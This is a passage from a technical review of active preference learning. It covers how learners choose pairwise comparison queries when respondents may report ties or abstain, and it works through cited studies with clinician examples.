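A learner with a fixed but wrong δ can ask the wrong question or misread the answer. For queries A and B, asking the wrong question loses fairly little information. Under the Rao-Kupper model, query A becomes more informative than query B once δ exceeds about 0.6. The secretaries who compared typewriter ribbons had an estimated δ of 0.36 to 0.40, and for someone with a δ of 0.4, query A gives 0.32 bits and query B gives 0.35. A learner that assumed δ = 1 would ask query A and lose about 0.03 bits.

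Misreading the answer can do more damage. Suppose the learner assumes δ = 1 but the clinician's δ is 3, so she reports a tie 91% of the time when d = 0 and 27% of the time when d = 4. A tie on query A should raise the probability that d = 0 to 77%, but the learner raises it to 92%. After ties on two such queries, the learner's probability would be 99% instead of 92%. This mistake leads the learner to underestimate how much a cautious person cares about.

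*Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010) is an early test of such a mismatch. The paper's system recommends products such as computers or houses and lets users say they are indifferent between two items. It takes indifference to mean that the items differ in value by at most 10 points, and a preference to mean a larger difference, on a scale where each attribute of a product can be worth up to 100.

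The simulated users followed a different rule by design. When two options differed in value by x points, a user reported indifference with probability exp(−x), which is 37% at 1 point and less than 1% at 5 points. Otherwise, she chose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The system therefore predicted far more indifference than users reported, and it overestimated the size of many preferences.

Guo and Sanner also chose queries by a different standard, the value of information. Their system estimates how much the user could lose if it stopped and recommended the option it currently rates highest, and asks the question that should reduce this loss the most. Learning how a user compares two houses she would never buy could produce a large information gain, but it wouldn't improve the recommendation.

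The system was tested on 20 invented products, 120 computers and 506 houses. Despite the mismatch, the strategies based on the value of information performed best on all three datasets. Checking every pair took about 10 seconds per question even with 20 products. Considering only pairs that included the current favourite cut this to about one second, with very little loss. After the second question, the full search always chose such a pair.

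These results suggest that a recommender can tolerate a poor model of indifference. But the simulated users could report indifference under every strategy, so the experiment doesn't show what the ties contributed or how much better the system would have done with the right threshold. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016) used the same rule for its simulated users, which made its results comparable but left the rule untested.

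### When to stop asking

Questions take up the respondent's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain. They prove that the learner should stop once no available query's information gain exceeds its penalty. Continuing in the hope of a better question later wouldn't help, because the expected information from several answers together is never more than the sum of what each question would be expected to reveal if asked now.

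The answer format can affect when this happens. If answering a question places a burden on the clinician equivalent to 0.33 bits, neither query A nor query B is worth asking under forced choice, but both are with a tie button at δ = 1. This assumes that the button doesn't change the burden. It might reduce the burden by saving her from having to search for a reason to choose, or increase it by giving her more to think about.

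The cost of a query can also represent its difficulty. In one simulation, the researchers assigned a lower cost to queries whose options differed mainly in one feature, assuming people would find them easier to interpret. They set the size of the cost using 100 simulated users and tested the stopping rule on another 100. The rule stopped close to the best point on every task.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended the method to robots that also learn from demonstrations, where the user guides the robot through the task. They prove that the learner should collect demonstrations first and then ask for comparisons, because it can then adapt its questions to what it has already learned. They note that a comparison with two possible answers can provide at most 1 bit of information. A third answer raises the limit to log₂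 3, or about 1.58 bits, although neither query A nor query B comes close to that limit.

### Tie answers in newer work

A tie button is of little use if the instructions discourage people from pressing it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, pressing an arrow key to choose a clip or the space bar to call the two equal. The instructions told them to avoid the space bar. To help with ambiguous pairs, the screen showed each clip's total reward.

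This display could make the learner look better than it is. If volunteers use the displayed total to settle close pairs, their answers contain information from the reward function that the learner is supposed to discover. The researchers respond that people didn't simply follow the total. In the kind of comparison they illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. That reply covers only pairs on which people had an opinion, whereas the display was meant to help them decide when they had none.

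Ties from simulated respondents avoid this problem but show less about people. In *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024), a program labels two clips equal when their true rewards differ by less than a fixed threshold. The learner picks queries at random from stored clips, so the experiments test how to learn from ties but don't address how to choose queries that produce useful ones.

Other recent methods choose queries actively but accept only two answers. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians which of two patient outcomes is better. It picks the query with the largest expected information gain about a treatment's average effect across the patients of interest, rather than about the clinician's values in general. A tie could be useful here because it would suggest that moving a patient from one outcome to the other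 makes little difference.

*CRED* (2026) tested a query-generation method on 25 participants, who answered six queries per task about robots handling objects or navigating. They found the method's queries easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those from the comparison methods. Like the 2019 study, this is evidence about how to choose queries, not about the value of a tie button.

Response times may offer some of the same information without a third button. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) starts from the finding that people tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they find the options nearly equal. A slow choice could then move the estimate of d towards zero, much as a tie does. However, the learner could wrongly treat someone who is torn, or who reads slowly, as nearly indifferent.

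Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, question the assumption that only close pairs are hard. In their model, a person has an ideal option, such as a particular shade of blue, and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. She perceives each squared distance with noise proportional to its size. If the squared distances are 1 and 4, the difference of 3 is fairly easy to notice. If they are 101 and 104, the difference is still 3, but the noise is about 35 times as large, so her choice is close to a coin flip.

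The learner places the two options on either side of its best guess at the respondent's ideal. If they are too close together, she can't tell them apart, and if they are too far apart, both are too far from her ideal for her to judge reliably. Information gain is therefore highest at a moderate distance. Nadagouda and colleagues attribute the unreliability to comparing items that are too dissimilar, but in their formula it depends on how far both options are from her ideal. If one option matches her ideal exactly, her choice is equally reliable however far away the other is.

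The model has no tie answer. If people abstained when both options were far from their ideal, a Rao-Kupper learner would treat each abstention as evidence that the options were close in value, even when the difference was large and the person couldn't judge it.

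## Choosing queries when the respondent may be unable to answer

A psychiatrist who declines to compare two answers about stents may not know enough to choose between them, in which case her abstention reveals little about what she values and the learner has used up a query. The learner can waste fewer queries by first estimating how likely she is to answer.

### Discounting by the response probability

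The response probability r is the chance that a query gets a choice and not an abstention. Suppose a clinician is equally likely to abstain whatever her values are and whichever option she would have picked. With probability r, the learner gets a choice that is as informative as under forced choice. With probability 1 − r, it gets an abstention that leaves its probabilities unchanged. The expected gain is therefore

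r × information gain

Query A from the previous section, which tests whether a clinician cares about references, yields 0.26 bits under forced choice, and query B yields 0.31. If she answers A 40% of the time and B 90% of the time, they yield 0.10 and 0.28 bits. If she answers A 90% of the time and B 50% of the time, they yield 0.23 and 0.16 bits, so the learner should ask A.

A learner that ignores r can keep asking the queries people are least likely to answer. An abstention doesn't change the learner's probabilities, so the same query still scores highest, and the learner asks it or a very similar one next. At r = 0.4, it needs 2.5 attempts on average to get one answer if attempts are independent. But someone who lacks the relevant knowledge will probably abstain every time.

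Abstaining is often quicker than choosing, which reduces the disadvantage of a low r. If choosing takes a minute and abstaining takes five seconds, query A takes 27 seconds on average at r = 0.4, and query B takes about 55 seconds at r = 0.9. Query A then yields 0.23 bits a minute and query B yields 0.31, a much smaller gap than in bits per query.

The learner also has to estimate r from past responses. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Robinson and colleagues that multiplies a query's ordinary score by the estimated r. An extension uses the upper end of the plausible range for r, so that the learner doesn't stop asking a type of query too soon. For example, a clinician who abstains on her first two cardiology queries has an observed response rate of zero, but someone who answers half of all such queries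 would abstain on the first two a quarter of the time.

### Abstentions that locate a boundary

Abstentions can be informative if people abstain more on some queries than on others. Suppose a learner shows a clinician answer B next to versions of answer A that differ only in length, scaled from 0 to 1. She prefers A if it exceeds a certain length, and the learner wants to find that length, where d = 0.

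Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, studied the equivalent problem for class labels, which assign an item to a category. Items below an unknown boundary belong to one class and items above it to the other. The labeller may give the wrong class or abstain. With Δ as an item's distance from the boundary, they consider three conditions:

- **Condition 1.** The labeller abstains at least as often on items nearer the boundary as on items further away. The labels she gives are wrong at most half the time.
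- **Condition 2.** Her abstention rate is at most 1 − f(Δ), where f never falls as the distance grows. Her labels are wrong at most ½(1 − CΔ^β) of the time, where C and β are constants.
- **Condition 3.** Her abstention rate is exactly 1 − f(Δ), and f falls by at least a fixed proportion whenever the distance shrinks by a third.

Under Condition 3, f(Δ) is the response probability r.

Their algorithm repeatedly queries three points that divide the interval into quarters. In one of their examples, the boundary is at 0.3 and r is √Δ, so the labeller answers 22% of the time at 0.25, 45% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.75. If the boundary were above 0.75, she would answer no more often at 0.75 than at 0.5. Once the learner has enough responses to be confident that she answers more often at 0.75, it discards the top quarter. It can also discard that quarter if most labels at 0.75 put the item above the boundary,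 because the boundary must then be lower. The learner then divides the remaining interval into quarters and repeats the process until the interval is short enough.

Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the boundary's position. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most about

ε^(−2β) / f(ε/2) queries under Conditions 1 and 2, and 1 / f(ε/2) queries under Conditions 1 and 3.

Under Condition 2, labels near the boundary may be right only slightly more than half the time, by a margin proportional to ε^β. Detecting this margin takes about ε^(−2β) labels, and each label takes about 1/f queries because the labeller often abstains. Under Condition 3, the learner can find the boundary without using the labels, by comparing response rates, which differ by a sizeable proportion however close the learner gets to the boundary.

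If r = Δ and β = 1, locating the boundary ten times as precisely takes about 1,000 times as many queries under the Condition 2 bound, but only ten times as many under Condition 3. Yan and colleagues also prove that, for response rates of this kind, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their algorithm works without being given f or β in advance.

Condition 3 suits someone who abstains because two options are close in value. It fails for a psychiatrist who abstains equally often on every stent query, because her abstentions don't indicate any particular length. In a similar example from the paper, the labeller abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so comparing abstention rates within that range doesn't help locate the boundary.

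The analysis also shows that forcing an answer can increase the number of queries a learner needs. Suppose a labeller abstains with probability 1 − Δ and is otherwise always right. The learner then needs about 1/ε queries, or about 1/ε² if the labeller guesses at random instead of abstaining. At ε = 0.01, these figures are 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Yan and colleagues explain that a noisy label might mislead the learner, whereas an abstention never does.

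That explanation depends on Condition 1. Suppose the clinician's boundary is at 0.1, but she abstains more often on longer answers because she doesn't finish reading them. She would then answer more often at 0.25 than at 0.5, so the learner would discard everything below 0.25, including the boundary. The algorithm also asks the same question many times and treats the responses as independent, which is unrealistic for a person who remembers her earlier answers.

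### Learning what a person will answer

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, assume instead that a labeller who abstains on an item will always abstain on it. Their learner keeps one set of hypotheses about the correct labels and another about when the labeller abstains. A label changes the probabilities in both sets, while an abstention changes only those about abstention. The abstention probabilities affect which item the learner chooses next, so the learner can move away from topics the labeller doesn't know.

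The learner picks the item with the highest score on

1 − (1 − r)² − r² × (sum of p²)

where r is its current estimate of the response probability and p is the probability it gives to each possible label. The formula treats abstention as one more possible answer. If the labeller always answers and there are two labels, the score is 2p(1 − p), the same as under volume removal.

As a result, the learner uses some of its queries to learn when the labeller abstains. An item that she always labels, with two equally likely labels, scores 0.50. If she labels it only two-thirds of the time, the score rises to 0.67. An item whose label the learner already knows scores 0.50 if she is equally likely to answer or abstain. Such queries can be useful early on, when knowing her habits improves many later choices, but they are wasted near the end of the query budget. For pairwise queries, the rule would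 also favour pairs of identical options, as volume removal does.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the rule achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible average score. They prove a similar worst-case guarantee for a rule that picks the item whose most likely response, counting abstention as a response, has the lowest probability. Both guarantees cover the labels and the abstention pattern together, so the learner may still learn less than 63% of what it could about the labels.

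Their experiments used newsgroup posts and a simulated labeller, and measured accuracy over 300 queries. When the labeller abstained on posts unrelated to the task, the new rules beat both random choice and ordinary active learning at abstention rates above 40%. When it abstained on the easiest posts, the new rules did well at abstention rates above 50%. When it abstained on the hardest posts, they helped only at rates between 20% and 40%, and outside that range no active method had much advantage over choosing at random.

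The new rules beat the alternatives on hard posts when the learner started with a good estimate of the abstention rates. That estimate came from the labeller's actual abstentions on the whole training set, which a real learner wouldn't have. The researchers suggest using records of earlier sessions with the same person instead.

If several people are available, the learner can also choose whom to ask. Zhong, Tang and Zhou, in *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option* (2015), train a model for each annotator that predicts whether she will give a label or press "unsure". Their learner picks the most informative item that at least one annotator should be able to label, and sends it to the annotator with the highest predicted reliability. If nobody seems able to label the most informative item overall, the learner also sends that item to the annotator with the highest predicted reliability,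 in case its predictions are wrong.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method with five people who sorted tweets into four topics. It was more accurate than three existing methods that discarded the "unsure" answers. When the same people labelled all 1,000 training tweets, they were unsure about 212 to 486 of them. The most accurate annotator was unsure about 398 and got 4% of the rest wrong, while another was unsure about only 267 and got 10% of the rest wrong. A model that treats answering as a sign of reliability would tend to rate the less accurate of these two as more reliable. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that falsely confident annotators are a problem for their method.

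Ding and Zhou (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, note that an "unsure" button can improve the quality of labels but may waste part of the budget when each query costs money. They analyse when the button reduces costs overall.

### The value of seeing whether someone answers

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan combine the discount for lost answers with the information in the abstentions themselves. They measure both with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an observation helps to estimate a model's parameters. For one query,

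query information = r J + r(1 − r) q q′

J is the information in a returned label, and r J is that information multiplied by the probability r of getting a label. The rest of the formula is the information gained from seeing whether the person answers. The vector q measures how much the log-odds of an answer change with each parameter, and q′ is q written as a row. With a single parameter, q q′ is q².

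Suppose the only unknown is a clinician's value difference d, and its true value is 1. A choice then carries J = 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 units of information about d. If she answers 60% of the time (r = 0.6) and the log-odds of an answer rise by 0.5 for each unit of d, the query provides 0.12 units from the choice and 0.06 from seeing whether she answers. If her response probability didn't depend on d, q would be zero and only the discounted value of the choice would remain. Seeing whether she answers also provides no information if r is 0 or 1, because the learner already knows whether she will.

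The figure of 0.06 units depends on the learner knowing how readily she abstains. Otherwise, an abstention could mean either that the query was hard or that she is cautious. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan therefore remove the part of the response information that unknown features of her abstention habits could explain, and sometimes nothing is left. They then weight the remaining information by how much it should reduce classification errors. More precise parameter estimates count only if they help locate the boundary between classes.

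In the main simulation, each case has a score drawn from a normal distribution, and the probability that it belongs to class 1 follows a logistic curve that crosses 50% at a score of 0.3. The labeller answers 40% of randomly chosen cases. In one condition, her response probability is the same for every case. In the other two, she answers less often when the class is more uncertain, and her response probability falls to 24% in one and 16% in the other at the 50% point.

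At 16%, a learner that assumes it will always get a label would query cases near 0.57. Discounting by r moves its choice away from the boundary to 1.30, where the labeller answers 49% of the time under the paper's formula, compared with 18% at 0.57. Adding the value of seeing whether the labeller answers moves the choice back slightly, to 1.22.

Abstentions on queries exactly at the boundary give no direct information about small changes in its position. The abstention rate peaks there, and a smooth curve is flat at its peak, so moving the boundary slightly would hardly change the rate. The Rao-Kupper tie rate is also flat at d = 0, so a tie can distinguish d = 0 from d = 4, as in query A, but not from d = 0.1.

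The table shows the average number of extra errors per 10,000 cases, compared with the best possible classifier, after 900 queries. The researchers ran each condition 500 times, and the learners estimated the labeller's response pattern as they went.

| Response probability at the boundary | Random queries | Most uncertain cases | Risk-based, ignoring r | Risk-based, discounted by r | Discounted, plus value of seeing a response |
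|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, same everywhere | 9.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 24% | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 16% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

When the labeller avoided uncertain cases, learners that ignored r did worse than random choice. At 16%, they got answers to only about 20% of their queries, while learners that took r into account got answers to 40%. Discounting by r removed most of the avoidable errors.

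The evidence that valuing the response itself also helps is weaker. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan tested this by removing that value from the full method's choice of queries. At 24%, this version made 4.7 extra errors per 10,000 cases after 900 queries, compared with 3.6 for the full method. The difference was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.01) but was only about one error per 10,000 cases. The full method also made fewer errors on average in the other five comparisons where the response probability varied, but those differences could be due to chance.

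They also tested the learners on 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people had sorted by product. Individual response rates ranged from 75% to 97%. The combined rate was 97% on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 83% on the hardest tenth. In the replay, a learner got an answer only where the real person had given one, but that answer was the benchmark category instead of the person's own label.

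After 300 initial queries and 600 additional ones, the full method misclassified 23.1% of new complaints, compared with 23.2% for the learner that only discounted by r. The 0.12-percentage-point gap was statistically significant overall, but for only one of the ten people individually. Discounting by r made no visible difference, probably because even the hardest complaints usually got an answer. After the first 150 additional queries, simply asking about the most uncertain complaints had worked best, with an error rate of 24.6% compared with 25.8% for the risk-based learners.

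### From class labels to comparisons

Part of this theory also applies to pairwise queries. The simulation's logistic curve for the two classes has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with "first preferred" and "second preferred" as the classes. The curve already allows for chance, so a noisy choice is not a problem in itself.

However, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that returned labels are correct and that, for a given case, abstention doesn't depend on the label. For comparisons, the second assumption is what makes it safe to delete ties. Davidson's model satisfies it, but the Rao-Kupper model doesn't, because its ties remove a larger share of the less preferred option's votes. If respondents follow the Rao-Kupper model, the learner should therefore treat a tie as a third answer with its own probability, as Bıyık and colleagues did.

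The classification method is designed to predict which side of a boundary each case falls on. This is suitable when a system only has to identify which option someone prefers, but training a reward model also requires estimating the size of the difference, which may call for different queries.

Learning from an abstention requires a model of why people abstain. Discounting a query's value by the probability of an answer is safer because it requires only an estimate of how often people answer, but it can still mislead if people who would prefer A abstain more often than those who would prefer B.

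### Avoiding ambiguous pairs

Research on robots and simulated control tasks has mostly tried to avoid queries that people can't answer. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *CLARIFY* that people struggle to compare two very similar clips of behaviour. They train a neural network to place each clip on a kind of map. Training moves two clips closer together if the respondent found them too similar to compare, and farther apart if she clearly preferred one. It also tends to group preferred clips together and rejected clips together.

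To choose new queries, the learner checks how often past pairs at each distance on the map got a clear answer, and favours distances where clear answers were common. Among the remaining candidates, it picks the pairs for which its reward models' predictions differ most. The learner trains the reward model only on clear preferences and uses abstentions only to choose queries.

The researchers compared CLARIFY with five other methods on nine simulated tasks, using programs that skipped some of the pairs. CLARIFY had the best average result on all nine tasks at the lower of two skip rates, and on eight at the higher rate. On a dial-turning task, for example, its robots succeeded 79% of the time at the higher rate, compared with 63% for the next best method. Results varied a lot between runs on some tasks, and each average covered only six runs. Mu and colleagues also report that people found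 the two options in its queries easier to tell apart.

CLARIFY assumes that people abstain because clips are similar. If the cardiologist couldn't choose between a long, careful answer and a short, readable one, the same training would place the two answers close together on the map. The learner would then treat them as alike and avoid asking about other pairs like this one, even though they involve the trade-off he finds hardest. CLARIFY also loses the information in ties, which made query A worth asking in the earlier example.

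### Hard questions left unasked

A learner that favours questions people can answer may learn least about the choices that matter most. How much harm this does depends on why people abstain. If a clinician abstains because two options are nearly equal in value to her, a system that later picks the worse one does little harm. But she may also abstain because she lacks knowledge or feels torn, in which case the options may differ greatly in value and a wrong guess could do serious harm.

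One remedy is to value an answer by how much it would improve decisions, as Guo and Sanner's recommender does, rather than by bits. Suppose that knowing a clinician's preference about stent advice would improve a system's recommendations by 10 points, and knowing her preference about formatting would improve them by 1 point. An answer to either query is worth 0.31 bits, but she answers the stent query 20% of the time and the formatting query 90% of the time. After discounting by these rates, the formatting query is worth more in bits (0.28 against 0.06), but the stent query is worth more in points (2 against 0.9). The learner should still discount by r, and switch to the formatting query if she answers fewer than 9% of stent queries.

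Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's learner already uses a decision-based measure, yet it moves away from the hardest cases. This works because every case in the simulation follows the same logistic curve, so easier cases also help to locate the boundary. People's values may not be so regular. If the cardiologist cares about caveats in routine cases but wants brevity in emergencies, his answers about routine cases will mislead the learner about emergencies. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan leave open how well their method works when the model is wrong. A learner can reduce this risk by using some of its queries on hard cases regardless of r, much as Zhong and colleagues' learner does with the most informative item.

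If one annotator can't identify a tweet's topic, the learner can ask another, because the correct topic doesn't depend on who labels it. A cardiologist can also judge whether the stent advice is accurate when a psychiatrist can't. But if the learner is estimating how the psychiatrist weighs thoroughness against brevity, the cardiologist's answer is evidence of the cardiologist's preferences instead. In Coyne's terms, annotators who supply evidence can often replace one another, but replacing a representative of the public changes whose views count.

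The learner could also give the respondent more information. If a short summary of the guidance raised the psychiatrist's response probability on a 0.26-bit query from 40% to 90%, the query would yield an extra 0.13 bits. That gain wouldn't justify half an hour of reading for one query, but it might if the summary helped with fifty. The summary would have to be neutral, since one that stressed the risk of bleeding could create the preference that the learner records. It would probably do little for the cardiologist, who already knows the guidance.
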